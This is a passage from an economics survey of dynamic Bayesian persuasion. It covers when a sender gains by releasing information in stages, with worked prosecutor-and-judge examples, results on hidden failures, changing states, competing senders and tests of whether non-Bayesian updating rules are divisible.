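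The best next experiment can depend on how many rounds remain. Ni and colleagues give an example in which the sender gets 1 if the receiver ends up certain of the state, whichever it is, and 0 otherwise. When her belief is 1/3, he has two experiments. The first reveals the state with probability 2/3 but otherwise leaves her stuck at 1/2. The second reveals it with probability only 1/2 but otherwise moves her to 2/3, where he has the same two experiments with the states swapped. He should use the second experiment until the last round and then switch to the first. With two rounds, he succeeds with probability 1/2 + 1/2 × 2/3 = 5/6. If he started with the first experiment, which is better when only one round remains, he would succeed with probability only 2/3.

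If there is no limit on rounds and an optimal plan exists, some optimal plan depends only on the current belief. Ni and colleagues show that, when the list of experiments is closed and the number of outcomes per experiment is bounded, an optimal plan exists exactly when plans approaching the best payoff share a common rate of finishing. Retesting with the 75% test violates this condition, because getting closer to the payoff of 0.533 always means testing the remaining negatives for longer.

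They also give a condition for a restricted sender to match the unrestricted optimum exactly, assuming that each informative experiment reduces the receiver's uncertainty by at least some fixed amount on average. The sender can match it if and only if he can keep her belief within a set of intermediate beliefs until it reaches one that the unrestricted optimum could use. From each belief in the set, some informative experiment must lead only to other beliefs in the set or to those final beliefs. For the judge, the final beliefs are 0 and 0.5, so any plan that sometimes moves her belief above 0.5 falls short of the optimum.

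### Compulsory tests

A later round may also be required. Su and colleagues study trials in which someone else has fixed some of the tests. For example, a regulator may prescribe part of a drug trial, or an investor may insist on its own checks of a start-up. In their basic model, the sender designs a first experiment with two outcomes, and each outcome leads to a fixed second test.

In one of their examples, test A has a pass rate of 80% in the state the sender wants the receiver to believe and 20% in the other, and test B has rates of 70% and 30%. With the judge's prior of 0.3, the prosecutor's best first experiment sends 80 of every 100 defendants, 16 of them guilty, to test A. The test points to guilt for 12.8 guilty defendants and 12.8 innocent ones, and the judge convicts them. The other 20 defendants, 14 of them guilty, go to test B. Because 70% of this group is guilty, even a result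 pointing to innocence leaves the judge at even odds, so she convicts all 20. In total, she convicts 45.6% of defendants.

That is better than the 42% from test B with no first experiment. It is also better than the usual persuasion design, in which one outcome proves innocence, because that design gives at most 42.9% here. But it is well below 60%, because the compulsory tests reveal more than the prosecutor would like.

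He gets the full 60% if one of the two fixed tests is uninformative. He runs the 3/7 experiment first, then sends the defendants with signal g to the uninformative test and the rest to the other test, which can't change the judge's mind about them. For longer trials, Su and colleagues work backwards from the last round, calculating the best conviction rate at each point as a function of the judge's belief. They also show that, after some simplification of the tree, the sender still gets the full conviction rate if every informative fixed test has an uninformative or sender-designed test as its alternative and the sender designs at least one experiment on every path.

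### A cap on information per round

Le Treust and Tomala (2019) study a sender who communicates through a channel of limited capacity. Ni and colleagues note that this restricts how informative his experiments can be. Whether extra rounds help depends on whether the capacity limit applies to each round or to all rounds combined.

We can measure the judge's uncertainty by entropy, which for a belief $b$ is $-b\log_2 b-(1-b)\log_2(1-b)$ bits. It is 1 bit at even odds and 0 at certainty. At the prior of 0.3 it is 0.88 bits, and the best unrestricted experiment reduces it to 0.6 on average, conveying 0.28 bits. Suppose the prosecutor can use any experiment that conveys at most 0.16 bits per round, about as much as one 75% test provides at this prior. In one round he can then convict about 52% of defendants, by moving the judge's belief to either 0.5 or roughly 0.09.

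With two rounds the prosecutor gets the full 60%. He first moves her belief to 0.42 or 0.03, and from either one he then moves it to 0.5 or 0. Each step conveys less than 0.16 bits. But if 0.16 bits is the cap for the whole trial, splitting the information across rounds doesn't help, and he is back to 52%. Average reductions in entropy add up across rounds, so a single experiment that combines the rounds conveys exactly as much as they do together and stays within the same cap.

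### A receiver who has to pay attention

The limit may come from the receiver. *Receiver Inattention and Persuading to Be Persuaded* (Zhang, 2024) gives the example of a founder who pitches to an investor during an elevator ride. The investor thinks the business has a 0.5 chance of success and will invest if that rises to at least 0.6. The best unrestricted pitch would win the investment with probability 5/6, but it takes too long. Two shorter pitches fit in the ride. Pitch A impresses the investor with probability 0.8 if the business is good and 0.2 if it is bad. Pitch B does so with probabilities 0.6 and 0.2.

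If the founder can make only one pitch, A is better because it succeeds with probability 0.5, compared with 0.4 for B. But if A fails, the investor's belief drops to 0.2, and neither pitch can then bring it back to 0.6. If B fails, the belief drops only to 1/3, and A can still succeed with probability 0.4. Starting with B and following with A therefore works with probability 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.64, so the founder does better by opening with the weaker pitch. A sender who always runs the best single experiment available, and considers another only if it fails, would start with A and miss this gain.

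In Zhang's full model, the receiver looks at an experiment only if its expected value to him is at least the cost of attention. If he is willing to look at the unrestricted optimum, no sequence can beat it, so the attention cost alone does not make staging worthwhile. If he is unwilling, staging helps exactly when some first experiment leaves enough room for another experiment after a failure without lowering the chance of immediate success too much.

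Zhang assumes that a failed attempt makes the receiver harder to engage. When this effect is strong, the sender gets no second chance if the best single experiment fails. Any sequence that beats it must begin with an experiment that lowers the receiver's belief less if it fails and leaves the receiver less convinced if it succeeds. The number of attempts worth making is sensitive to the details of the attention cost, which makes the model difficult to apply because such costs are hard to observe. Zhang also finds that even with unlimited attempts, the sender can't reach the payoff he would get from a fully attentive receiver.

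### Senders who hide their failures

So far the receiver has seen every experiment. Suppose instead that the prosecutor tests in private and shows the judge only the results he likes. *Bayesian Persuasion without Commitment* (Arieli and Stewart, 2026) shows that he may still get his full 60%. In the paper's model, the sender can always run at least one experiment, but the maximum number is random and known only to him.

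Their construction works as follows for the judge. Let the prosecutor be able to run exactly $k$ tests with probability $(1/2)^k$. He designs a test that gives g for every guilty defendant and 3/11 of the innocent, runs it as often as he can, and shows the judge one g if he has any. For an innocent defendant, the chance that he has none is

$$\sum_{k=1}^{\infty}\left(\tfrac12\right)^k\left(\tfrac{8}{11}\right)^k=\tfrac47.$$

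He therefore produces a g for 3/7 of the innocent, just as in the best public experiment. Taken at face value, a g would raise the judge's belief to 0.61, but she suspects that he has hidden some failures and discounts it to 0.5, which is still enough to convict. The test must be stricter than the public one by exactly enough to offset her discount. The sender cannot raise the conviction rate above 60%, because in equilibrium the judge's beliefs still average to her prior.

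Arieli and Stewart prove that such an equilibrium exists if the receiver has a "punishing" response to unexpected disclosures, one that is no better for the sender in any state than the actions he hopes to induce. Such a response always exists if the sender cares only about the action. But in their main theorem, the receiver may believe anything after an unexpected disclosure, even that a defendant is innocent when the evidence proves guilt.

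In *Bayesian Persuasion with Selective Disclosure*, Dai, Fudenberg and Pei rule out such beliefs. Their sender runs one public experiment and can then run more in private, up to a capacity that only he knows. If the receiver also knew this capacity, the sender could use it up on uninformative experiments and disclose them all to prove that he had hidden nothing, so repetition would fully replace commitment.

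When the judge does not know the prosecutor's capacity, the outcome depends on whether the best public experiment produces only what Dai, Fudenberg and Pei call credible beliefs. A belief is credible if the sender could not gain by proving any state that it leaves possible. The beliefs produced by the prosecutor's experiment are credible because at 0.5 he already gets his conviction, and at 0 there is nothing left to prove. He can therefore get 60% in some equilibrium, however unsure the judge is about his capacity. But if his capacity has no upper limit, there is also an equilibrium in which he reveals everything and gets 30%.

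With more than two actions, credibility can fail. Suppose the receiver chooses 0, 2 or 3, and the sender's payoff equals her choice. She chooses 2 if her belief that the state is good is at least 1/3, and 3 if it is at least 2/3. At a prior of 0.2, the best public experiment raises her belief to 1/3 with probability 0.6 and lowers it to 0 otherwise, for an expected payoff of 1.2. But at 1/3, a sender with a spare private experiment would use it to learn the state and disclose it if it was good, raising her action to 3. The receiver knows this, so if the sender discloses nothing, her belief falls below 1/3 and she chooses 0. If the sender has one spare experiment with probability 1/2 and none otherwise, the formula in *Bayesian Persuasion with Selective Disclosure* gives a best equilibrium payoff of 1.05, compared with 0.6 from full disclosure.

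The loss depends on how uncertain the receiver is about the sender's capacity. In settings like this one, where higher states favour higher actions, if the best experiment produces a non-credible belief, then some beliefs the receiver could hold about the sender's capacity keep him below the full-commitment payoff. One example is the belief that a large number of capacities are equally likely. If she is nearly sure of his capacity, some equilibrium brings him close to the full-commitment payoff. An earlier version of the paper shows that these results also hold if the sender knows his capacity before choosing the public experiment.

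The two papers disagree less than their main results suggest. Arieli and Stewart also consider receivers who respect conclusive evidence, and they then need the same credibility condition for senders who care only about the action. The choice between the two kinds of equilibrium matters only if the sender can run experiments that rule out a state. If he can, it is hard to see why a receiver would ignore the proof, so the credibility condition seems the right one to check.

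## Check whether anything happens between messages

Suppose again that the receiver is fully Bayesian and the sender can run any experiment at no cost, but now the receiver has to act, the state changes, or another sender steps in before the last message. Only some of these events give the sender a reason to release his information in stages.

### Making the same choice repeatedly

Suppose the judge decides every month whether to keep the defendant in custody. She holds him if she puts the probability of guilt at 0.5 or more, and the prosecutor gets a payoff of 1 for each month of custody. Should the prosecutor hold some evidence back for later months?

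The prosecutor gains nothing by releasing information gradually. Whatever he has revealed by a given month, the judge's possible beliefs that month average to 0.3, so she holds at most 60% of defendants. If he runs the 3/7 experiment at the start, she holds 60% in the first month. Guilt doesn't change and she hears nothing new, so she holds the same 60% in every later month, which is the most any plan can achieve.

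Releasing information in stages is therefore not worthwhile just because the receiver acts between messages. The theorem assumes that she acts only once, but it also holds when she acts repeatedly, at least when she faces the same choice each time and bases it only on her current belief.

### Choices that need different evidence

Now suppose the judge makes two decisions. She first decides whether to hold the defendant before trial, which requires a belief of at least 0.4 that he is guilty, and later whether to convict him, which requires at least 0.5. The prosecutor gets 1 if she holds the defendant and another 1 if she convicts him.

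If he releases information only at the start, the 3/7 experiment is still his best choice. The judge holds and later convicts 60 defendants in 100, so he averages 0.6 + 0.6 = 1.2 per defendant. He can do better with two experiments. The first incriminates all 30 guilty defendants and 45 of the 70 innocent ones. The judge's belief that any one of these 75 is guilty is 30/75 = 0.4, so she holds them all. Before the trial, the second experiment clears 15 of the 45 innocent defendants she is holding. Her belief about the remaining 60 rises to 0.5, so she convicts them. The prosecutor now averages 0.75 + 0.6 = 1.35 per defendant.

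The gain comes from the 15 innocent defendants whom the judge held and then acquitted. She would have released them if she had seen all the evidence at once, but by the time she saw the rest, she could not undo the detention. The gain also depends on the order of the decisions. If she had to make the more demanding decision first, the prosecutor would get only 1.2 again, because once he had shown her enough to convict 60 defendants, she would know that the other 40 were innocent.

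Khantadze, Kremer and Skrzypacz (2024), in *Persuasion with Multiple Actions*, work out when this kind of staging helps the sender. In their model, several receivers make one irreversible choice each, or one receiver makes several. All signals are public, and the sender's payoffs from the choices add up. To get an upper bound on the sender's total payoff, we concavify the payoff from each choice separately and add the results. Here the bound is 0.3/0.4 + 0.3/0.5 = 1.35, which the two-stage plan reaches.

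Their theorem is that the best sequential procedure beats the best single public signal exactly when the single signal falls short of this bound. To see why, suppose it does. Then for at least one choice, the sender would have picked a different signal if that choice were the only one. The ideal signal for that choice would move the belief to the two ends of a straight segment of the taut string. If the actual signal sometimes leaves the belief between those ends, the sender can put that choice last and reveal more before it. If the signal always takes the belief to the ends or past them, he can put that choice first, show a blurred version of the signal that lands exactly on the ends, and release the rest afterwards. In both cases, the other choices are made with the same information as before, so his total rises.

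Sequential release adds nothing to the monthly custody decision, because a single signal already reaches the bound. It also adds nothing when the choices concern unrelated facts, since one announcement can then include the ideal signal for each choice.

A fixed order of decisions may improve on a single signal but still fall short of the bound. In an example adapted from Khantadze and colleagues, exactly one of two suspects is guilty, each with probability 0.5, and a judge needs a belief of at least 0.8 in a suspect's guilt to convict. With one public signal, the prosecutor gets at most one conviction. If he tries the suspects in a fixed order and reveals more evidence between the trials, he averages 1.156 convictions. If he can choose whom to try first after seeing some evidence, he reaches the bound of 1.25. His first experiment leaves the judge's belief at 0.8 for one suspect and 0.2 for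 the other, and he tries the one at 0.8 first. A second experiment then raises the belief about the other from 0.2 to 0.8 with probability 1/4, so he convicts both a quarter of the time, even though everyone knows that only one is guilty.

Khantadze and colleagues prove that a sender with this flexibility can always reach the bound. He reveals information in steps small enough that no belief jumps past an end of its segment, and asks for each decision when the relevant belief reaches either end.

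### A state that changes

In these examples the facts were settled before the first message. Staging can also pay if they change in the meantime.

In *Beeps*, Ely (2017) studies a sender who watches a changing state and sends messages about it over time. His main example is a researcher who has just emptied her inbox and started work. Emails arrive at random, and she stops to check once she thinks the probability that one is waiting exceeds some threshold. The sender wants her to keep working. Let the threshold be 0.5 and the average arrival rate be one email an hour.

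Without notifications, she believes that an email has arrived within $t$ hours with probability $1-e^{-t}$, which reaches 0.5 after $\ln 2$ = 0.69 hours, or 42 minutes. A message at the start would be useless, since she already knows the inbox is empty. But if the computer beeps whenever an email arrives, silence means there is nothing to read. She then works until the first email, which arrives after an hour on average.

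A delayed beep is even better. Suppose the computer beeps 42 minutes after each email arrives. As long as she has heard nothing, she knows that no email came more than 42 minutes ago. One may have come since, but the probability never exceeds 0.5, so she works until the first beep.

| Policy | Average time before she checks |
|---|---|
| No notifications | 42 minutes |
| Immediate beep | 60 minutes |
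| One full report, after 42 minutes | 62 minutes |
| Immediate beep for a random three emails in four | 70 minutes |
| Beep delayed by 42 minutes | 102 minutes |

Ely shows that the delayed beep is optimal however much the sender discounts the future. Under this policy, the sender withholds information while the researcher would work anyway, then reveals just enough to keep her at the threshold.

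Renault, Solan and Vieille (2014), in *Optimal Dynamic Information Provision*, find the same pattern in a model of investment advice. An adviser earns a fee in every period in which a client invests, and the client invests whenever the expected return is not negative. Telling him something about today's state may earn her today's fee, but if that state helps to predict tomorrow's, it also reduces her information advantage in later periods. When the client is already willing to invest, the adviser should reveal nothing, because she can wait until tomorrow to tell him anything she knows today.

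Suppose that an investment is good with probability 0.3 and that the client invests only if he believes this probability is at least 0.5. Each month, conditions have a 20% chance of being redrawn, with the same 0.3 probability of being good. In the first month, the adviser moves the client's belief to 0.5 with probability 0.6 and to 0 otherwise. By the next month, a belief of 0.5 has fallen to 0.46, so he stops investing unless he gets further news. An experiment starting from 0.46 lets her restore his belief to 0.5 with probability 0.92. A belief of 0 has risen to 0.06, and from there she can raise it to 0.5 with probability 0.12. The chance that he invests in the second month is therefore 0.6 × 0.92 + 0.4 × 0.12 = 0.6, and it stays at 0.6 in every later month.

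That is the maximum for each month, and no single message at the start can match it. A stronger opening message would last longer but succeed less often. Even if she reveals the state fully, she convinces him only 30% of the time, and the effect wears off after six months.

Renault and colleagues call the adviser's policy here greedy. In each period it maximises the current chance of investment and reveals no more than that requires. They prove that it is optimal whenever there are two states, regardless of how the state changes or how patient the adviser is. With more states it is often still optimal, but they give a counterexample. The adviser may do better to wait if the client's belief is about to drift, without any news, to a point where persuasion is easier.

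### A receiver who looks ahead

The researcher and the client act on what they currently believe. A receiver who looks ahead may also act to get information the sender will give her later, so future information works as a reward.

In *Moving the Goalposts*, Ely and Szydlowski (2020) apply this idea to an employer who knows how long a task will take and a worker who doesn't. Suppose the worker earns 3 for completing the task, and each week of work costs him 1. The task is worth doing if it is easy and takes two weeks, but not if it is hard and takes four. The worker thinks the task is easy with probability 0.3 and cannot tell by himself when he has finished. The employer wants him to work as long as possible.

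If the employer can speak only at the start, the worker will work for two weeks if he thinks the task is easy with probability at least 2/3. The employer can bring him to that belief 45% of the time. He then stops after two weeks, because two more would cost him 2 for a one-third chance of earning 3. The employer therefore gets 0.9 weeks of work on average.

Suppose the employer also promises to tell him after two weeks whether he has finished. A belief of 0.5 is now enough to get him started, since he gains 1 if the task is easy and loses 1 if it is hard. The employer can produce that belief 60% of the time. After two weeks, half of the workers who started learn that their task is hard. They carry on, because two more weeks of work will earn them the payment of 3. Those who start work 3 weeks on average, so the overall average doubles to 0.6 × 3 = 1.8 weeks. As in Ely and Szydlowski's solution,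 the worker finishes a hard task that he would have refused if he had known at the outset that it was hard.

Staging is not always worthwhile, even with a forward-looking receiver. In *Motivating Effort with Information about Future Rewards* (Liu, 2021), a laboratory head knows how valuable a project is to a postdoc, who can quit at any time. Both can see when the project is complete. If the project's value is unrelated to how long it takes, the head gains from staging only if she is less patient than the postdoc.

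This is because delay brings her gains sooner and her losses later. Under the best single disclosure, the postdoc either quits at once or is just willing to start. If she postpones the disclosure, he works in the meantime whatever the project's value, but to make that worth his while she must later tell him more, and he then abandons more of the poor projects. Only an impatient head prefers this. Her best policy is to say nothing for as long as he is willing to work uninformed, and then reveal everything.

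Liu finds a second reason for staging if valuable projects tend to finish sooner. The longer a project drags on, the worse it looks, so a postdoc who hears nothing eventually quits. Staging always helps in this case, because the head can tell him the truth just as he is about to quit, and he then stays until the end if the project is good. A patient head does best by revealing the truth at a random time, at a rate that exactly offsets the postdoc's growing pessimism.

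When the employer designs both pay and feedback, the best scheme can also start with a period without feedback for the worker. Ely, Georgiadis and Rayo (2025) find this in *Feedback Design in Dynamic Moral Hazard* for the case where performance can be measured only as success or failure.

These policies rely on the sender keeping a promise about later messages. *Persuading the Principal to Wait* studies a sender who wants a decision-maker to delay an irreversible step, and who can commit to today's test but not tomorrow's. If he wants much more delay than the decision-maker does, he releases information a little at a time. With full commitment, he would release it all at once, but late. A sender may therefore release information gradually because he can't make a binding promise, even when another policy would be better for him.

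Che, Kim and Mierendorff (2020), in *Keeping the Listener Engaged*, remove the same kind of commitment and add a small cost of listening. In their model, information takes time to produce, and the receiver can stop listening and act at any moment. Our judge decides 70 cases in 100 correctly with or without the prosecutor's best experiment, so she has no reason to listen to it if listening has any cost.

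The sender would like to promise the receiver more information than that, but she may not believe him. If she is about to give up, he will try whatever is most likely to persuade her immediately, which is too uninformative to be worth her time. So there is an equilibrium in which she never listens. In other equilibria, she expects useful evidence and gets it. If he stops providing it, she waits for him to resume instead of convicting, so he gains nothing by holding back.

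As the cost of listening shrinks to zero, these equilibria range from the sender's best single experiment to full disclosure. In the judge example, the conviction rate could be anywhere from about 60% down to about 30%, so the extra time never helps the prosecutor get above 60%.

### When the path of beliefs matters

The receiver may also care about how her beliefs move, as audiences do in *Suspense and Surprise*. Ely and colleagues base suspense on the variance of the next period's beliefs, so we can calculate how much a sports league, for example, gains from releasing information in stages.

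Take a match that either team is equally likely to win. Before it starts, the variance of the final belief (which will be 0 or 1) is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. A Bayesian's successive changes of belief are uncorrelated, so their variances add up to this total however the league spreads them out. Let the suspense in each period be the square root of that period's variance. If the variance is the same in each of $T$ periods, total suspense is

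$$T\sqrt{\frac{0.25}{T}}=0.5\sqrt{T}.$$

Revealing the result at once gives 0.5, spreading it over four periods gives 1, and spreading it over 100 gives 5. Because the square root is concave, an even spread is better than any uneven one.

An even spread is also feasible. After $t$ periods the belief must be at one of two points, $0.5\pm0.5\sqrt{t/T}$. With four periods, it moves first to 0.75 or 0.25, then to about 0.85 or 0.15, then to 0.93 or 0.07, and finally to 1 or 0. From 0.75, it rises to 0.85 with probability 0.85 and otherwise drops to 0.15. The favoured state usually becomes a little more likely, but there is always a chance of a large reversal.

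People may not value all movements of belief equally, though. In *The Thrill of Gradual Learning*, Gul, Natenzon and colleagues (2024) had 125 students each choose one of three boxes and then decide how to learn what was in it. In one problem, only one of the boxes held a prize, worth $10. A student could have her own box opened first and know the result immediately, or have the other two opened first, a minute apart. If she chose to wait, the first box opened either held the prize, which reduced her chance of winning from 1/3 to zero, or was empty, which raised it to 1/2. Most students preferred this gradual option.

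In another problem, two of the three boxes held prizes. If students waited, the first box opened would either guarantee a win, if it was empty, or lower the chance of winning from 2/3 to 1/2. Students were more inclined to want the answer immediately in this problem. Beliefs move by the same amounts in the two problems but in opposite directions, so any measure based only on the size of the movements predicts the same preference in both. That rules out suspense and surprise, at least in the forms Gul and colleagues consider, as explanations of the difference. They suggest that people give special weight to the best and worst moments along the way. If they are right, a designer needs to know which direction the partial news will take as well as how evenly to spread it.

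### Senders who take turns

Another sender may also act between messages. As we saw, a defence lawyer who can respond to the prosecutor's evidence lowers the conviction rate from 60% to 30%. Wu (2018), in *Sequential Bayesian Persuasion*, derives this by concavifying twice, starting with the sender who moves last.

Let $\mu$ be the judge's belief when the lawyer's turn comes. At 0.5 or below, the lawyer does nothing and wins an acquittal. The judge must now acquit when she is indifferent, since otherwise the lawyer would aim for a belief just below 0.5. Above 0.5, the lawyer splits the judge's belief between 0.5 and 1 and wins with probability $2-2\mu$. The prosecutor's chance of a conviction is 0 up to a belief of 0.5 and $2\mu-1$ above it. This graph bends upwards, so a string stretched over it is a straight line that touches it only at 0 and 1. The prosecutor's best first move is therefore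 to reveal everything, which gives him a 0.3 chance of a conviction.

The lawyer then has nothing to add. Wu proves that there is always an equilibrium in which at most one sender reveals anything. Li and Norman (2021), in *Sequential persuasion*, show that any equilibrium has an equivalent in which only the first sender provides information. That sender reveals in advance whatever the others would have revealed.

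The order in which senders move can nevertheless change what the receiver learns. In an example from Li and Norman, two senders (call them Ann and Bob) try to influence a receiver who starts with a belief above 2/3. Ann alone would split that belief between 1/2 and 1. Bob likes the receiver to end at 2/3. If Ann moves last, she will split a belief of 2/3. Every uncertain belief Bob might leave then leads to the outcomes he likes least, so he reveals everything. If Bob moves last, he leaves a belief of 2/3 alone, so Ann can split the starting belief between 2/3 and 1. The receiver then learns less than she would from Ann alone.

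Except under knife-edge preferences, adding a sender who moves before all the others never makes the result less informative, because the later senders will still break up every belief they would have broken up without the new sender.

Extra turns for the same senders add little. A belief is stable if no sender still to move wants to split it further. Li and Norman prove that deleting every turn except each sender's last doesn't change which beliefs are stable, because a sender can reveal in his last turn anything he could have revealed earlier. The opening turn can still matter because whoever moves first chooses among the possible combinations of stable beliefs. A sender may therefore gain from speaking first and then again later, though not when there are only two states.

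Courts allow repeated rebuttals. In the lawsuit over Harvard's treatment of Asian-American applicants, each side's economist answered the other's reports in several rounds. Li and Norman's result means that, apart from a possible advantage of going first, strategy alone cannot explain why each expert needed more than one turn. Li and Norman suggest that experts may know different things, or that a single argument can convey only a limited amount of information.

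## Test whether the receiver's updating rule is divisible

Every receiver so far has updated by Bayes' rule. People often depart from it, for instance by changing their beliefs too little in response to new evidence. Whether a sender can exploit such a bias by releasing information in stages depends on whether the receiver's updating rule is divisible. A rule is divisible if she reaches the same final belief whether she processes signals together or one at a time. We can check this by arithmetic, and if the rule is divisible, a single experiment is still enough.

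### Biases that depend only on the correct belief

The usual framework for persuading a biased receiver comes from *Non-Bayesian Persuasion* (de Clippel and Zhang, 2022). It assumes that the receiver's new belief depends only on her prior and the correct posterior, which is the one Bayes' rule would give. Such an updating rule is called a systematic distortion. We write $D_p(q)$ for the belief that a receiver with prior $p$ holds when the correct posterior is $q$, so $D_p(q)=q$ for a Bayesian.

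Under conservative updating, the receiver moves only part of the way from her prior to the correct posterior:

$$D_p(q)=w\,p+(1-w)\,q,$$

where $w$ is between 0 and 1. Grether's rule, named after the economist David Grether, instead raises the prior to the power $\alpha$ and the signal's likelihood to the power $\beta$. With $\alpha=1$ the prior keeps its normal weight, and for two states the rule is

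$$\text{new odds}=\text{prior odds}\times(\text{likelihood ratio})^{\beta}.$$

A receiver with $\beta$ below 1 under-reacts to evidence, and one with $\beta$ above 1 over-reacts. This rule is also a systematic distortion, because the likelihood ratio is the correct posterior odds divided by the prior odds.

The definition leaves out some familiar mistakes. It excludes a judge who is more impressed by a DNA match than by an equally strong eyewitness account, because her beliefs differ in the two cases even though the correct posterior is the same. Kobayashi points out that correlation neglect, in which people treat overlapping reports as independent, is also outside the framework.

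### One round of persuasion

With one experiment, the prosecutor can still find his best payoff by concavification. The judge's beliefs may no longer average to the prior. But the prosecutor is Bayesian and knows how she updates, and the correct posteriors do average to the prior. We therefore put the correct posterior on the horizontal axis and plot the prosecutor's payoff from whatever the judge does at her distorted belief. In symbols, he maximises

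$$\sum_q \tau(q)\,\hat v\big(q,D_p(q)\big)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \sum_q \tau(q)\,q=p,$$

where $\tau(q)$ is the probability of the correct posterior $q$, and $\hat v$ is his expected payoff when the correct belief is $q$ and the judge acts on $D_p(q)$. We did the same thing for a judge whose prior differed from the prosecutor's.

A conservative judge with $w=0.5$ and the usual prior of 0.3 convicts if 0.5 × 0.3 + 0.5 × $q$ is at least 0.5, which requires the correct posterior $q$ to be at least 0.7. The step in the graph moves from 0.5 to 0.7, and the best conviction rate falls from 60% to 0.3/0.7, or about 43%.

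A judge who follows Grether's rule with $\beta=0.5$ and has prior odds of 3 to 7 reaches even odds when the square root of the likelihood ratio is 7/3, so the ratio itself must be 49/9. The correct posterior odds are then 7 to 3, which is again a belief of 0.7. The same experiment, which sends signal g for all the guilty and 9/49 of the innocent, therefore gets the prosecutor 43% from her as well.

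The sender has reason to care which of these judges he faces if he has two experiments, but not if he has only one. Azrieli and Das explain that concavification can fail over several rounds because different sequences of signals may lead to the same correct posterior but leave the receiver with different beliefs. The sender's payoff is then no longer a function of the correct posterior, so there is no single graph to concavify.

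### Running the test

Choose a prior and two signals. To process the signals together, multiply their likelihood ratios, find the correct posterior and apply the distortion once. To process them one at a time, apply the distortion after the first signal, treat the resulting belief as the new prior, and repeat with the second signal. The second procedure assumes that the receiver carries her distorted belief forward to the next signal, as Kobayashi does throughout and Azrieli and Das do for most of their paper.

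Let the prior be 0.5, and let each signal be a "yes" or "no" from a test that is right 75% of the time, with independent errors. The likelihood ratio is 3 for a "yes" and 1/3 for a "no".

For Grether's rule with $\alpha=1$, taking logarithms gives

$$\ln(\text{final odds})=\ln(\text{prior odds})+\beta\ln L_1+\beta\ln L_2,$$

where $L_1$ and $L_2$ are the two likelihood ratios. If the receiver processes the signals together, she adds $\beta\ln(L_1L_2)$, which is the same amount. The grouping makes no difference, and neither does the order. The rule passes for every prior and every pair of signals.

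For conservative updating with $w=0.5$, a "yes" would take a Bayesian from 0.5 to 0.75, so the receiver moves halfway, to 0.625. A "no" would then take a Bayesian from 0.625 (odds of 5 to 3) to 0.357 (odds of 5 to 9), so the receiver moves to 0.491. If the "no" comes first, she ends at 0.509. If both results come in one report, the Bayesian posterior equals her prior, so she stays at 0.5.

| Signals, in order | Correct posterior | Grether (β = 0.5), together | Grether, one at a time | Conservative (w = 0.5), together | Conservative, one at a time |
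|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| yes, yes | 0.9 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.7 | 0.729 |
| yes, no | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.491 |
| no, yes | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.509 |
| no, no | 0.1 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.3 | 0.271 |

The differences are small, but they can change the action. A judge who convicts at 0.5 would acquit after "yes, no" and convict after "no, yes", on the same evidence.

The later signal has more influence because conservative updating averages probabilities, while evidence adds up in log-odds. The "yes" raised her belief by 0.125, half the distance from 0.5 to 0.75. The "no" then lowered it by 0.134, half the distance from 0.625 to 0.357. The effect can become large over a longer series. Ten "yes" results followed by ten "no" results cancel out for a Bayesian, but they move this receiver from 0.5 to about 0.18, or to about 0.82 if the order is reversed.

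*Divisible Updating* uses this kind of case to argue that people should want their updating to be divisible. Someone may think it sensible never to change her mind on uninformative evidence, such as a balanced set of results. But if her rule isn't divisible, she can end up treating that set as strong evidence just because she processed it piece by piece.

Changing the order of the signals is not enough to test a rule, though. Swapping two "yes" results changes nothing, yet conservative updating gives 0.7 if they come together and 0.729 if they come separately. The 2018 version of *Divisible Updating* has an example in which a bus comes in each period with probability 0.75 if the service is good and 0.25 if it is bad. Two people who update conservatively with $w=0.5$ both start with a belief of 0.5 that the service is good. One waits at the stop for two periods without seeing a bus. The other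 arrives at the end of the second period and hears that none has come. They now have the same information, but the person who waited puts the probability of a good service at 0.271 and the late arrival puts it at 0.3.

So unless a rule is divisible, we can't work out what someone will believe from the rule alone. We also need to know how she divided up the evidence.

A single mismatch is enough to fail a rule, but agreement on a few pairs of signals is not enough to pass it. The general requirement is

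$$D_p(r)=D_{D_p(q)}(\tilde r)$$

for all beliefs $p$, $q$ and $r$ that rule nothing out. Here $q$ is the correct posterior after the first signal, $r$ is the correct posterior after both, and $\tilde r$ is where the second signal would take a Bayesian who started from the receiver's distorted belief $D_p(q)$. The left-hand side does not contain $q$, so the condition means that the receiver's final belief cannot depend on where the evidence stood halfway.

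### What divisible rules have in common

We can't check every pair of signals by hand, but there is a general description of the rules that pass. In *Divisible Updating*, Cripps proves that a divisible rule works in three steps, provided that it meets some other conditions. It transforms the receiver's belief into a "shadow" prior, applies Bayes' rule to that, and transforms the result back. If $F$ is the transformation and $\mu$ the receiver's belief, her new belief after signal $s$ is

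$$F^{-1}\!\left(\frac{F(\mu)(\omega)\,\pi(s\mid\omega)}{\sum_{\omega'}F(\mu)(\omega')\,\pi(s\mid\omega')}\right).$$

$F$ must be one-to-one and reach every belief that rules nothing out. Bayes' rule is the case where $F$ changes nothing.

The other conditions are that uninformative experiments leave beliefs unchanged, that the names of the signals don't matter, and that there is at least one starting belief from which the right signal could move the receiver to any other belief (again leaving aside certainty). For each of those other beliefs, only one set of relative likelihoods for the signal may lead there. Conservative updating fails this last condition as well as the divisibility test. With $w=0.5$, no single signal can move the receiver from 0.5 to a belief above 0.75.

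For Grether's rule with $\alpha=1$, the transformation is

$$F(\mu)(\omega)=\frac{\mu(\omega)^{1/\beta}}{\sum_{\omega'}\mu(\omega')^{1/\beta}}.$$

With two states and $\beta=0.5$, this squares the odds. The judge's prior odds of 3 to 7 become shadow odds of 9 to 49, a shadow belief of 0.155. A signal with a likelihood ratio of 49/9 makes the shadow odds even. Her actual odds are the square root of the shadow odds, so they are also even, and she convicts.

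The transformation also explains why the prosecutor gains nothing from a second round with this judge. Her shadow belief follows Bayes' rule exactly and determines what she does, so he is in effect facing a Bayesian judge who has a prior of 0.155 and convicts at 0.5. As we saw earlier, extra rounds don't help a sender when a Bayesian receiver only starts from a different prior.

With two states, there is a convenient way to recognise a divisible rule. Some score $g$ of the receiver's belief must go up by the log-likelihood ratio of every signal she sees:

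$$g(\text{new belief})=g(\text{old belief})+\ln L.$$

For a Bayesian, the score is the log-odds. For Grether's rule with $\alpha=1$, it is the log-odds divided by $\beta$. *Divisible Updating* also describes a rule whose score is a constant times $1/(1-\mu)-1/\mu$, where $\mu$ is the belief in one of the states. Finding a score like these shows that a rule passes the test, while a single mismatch shows that it fails.

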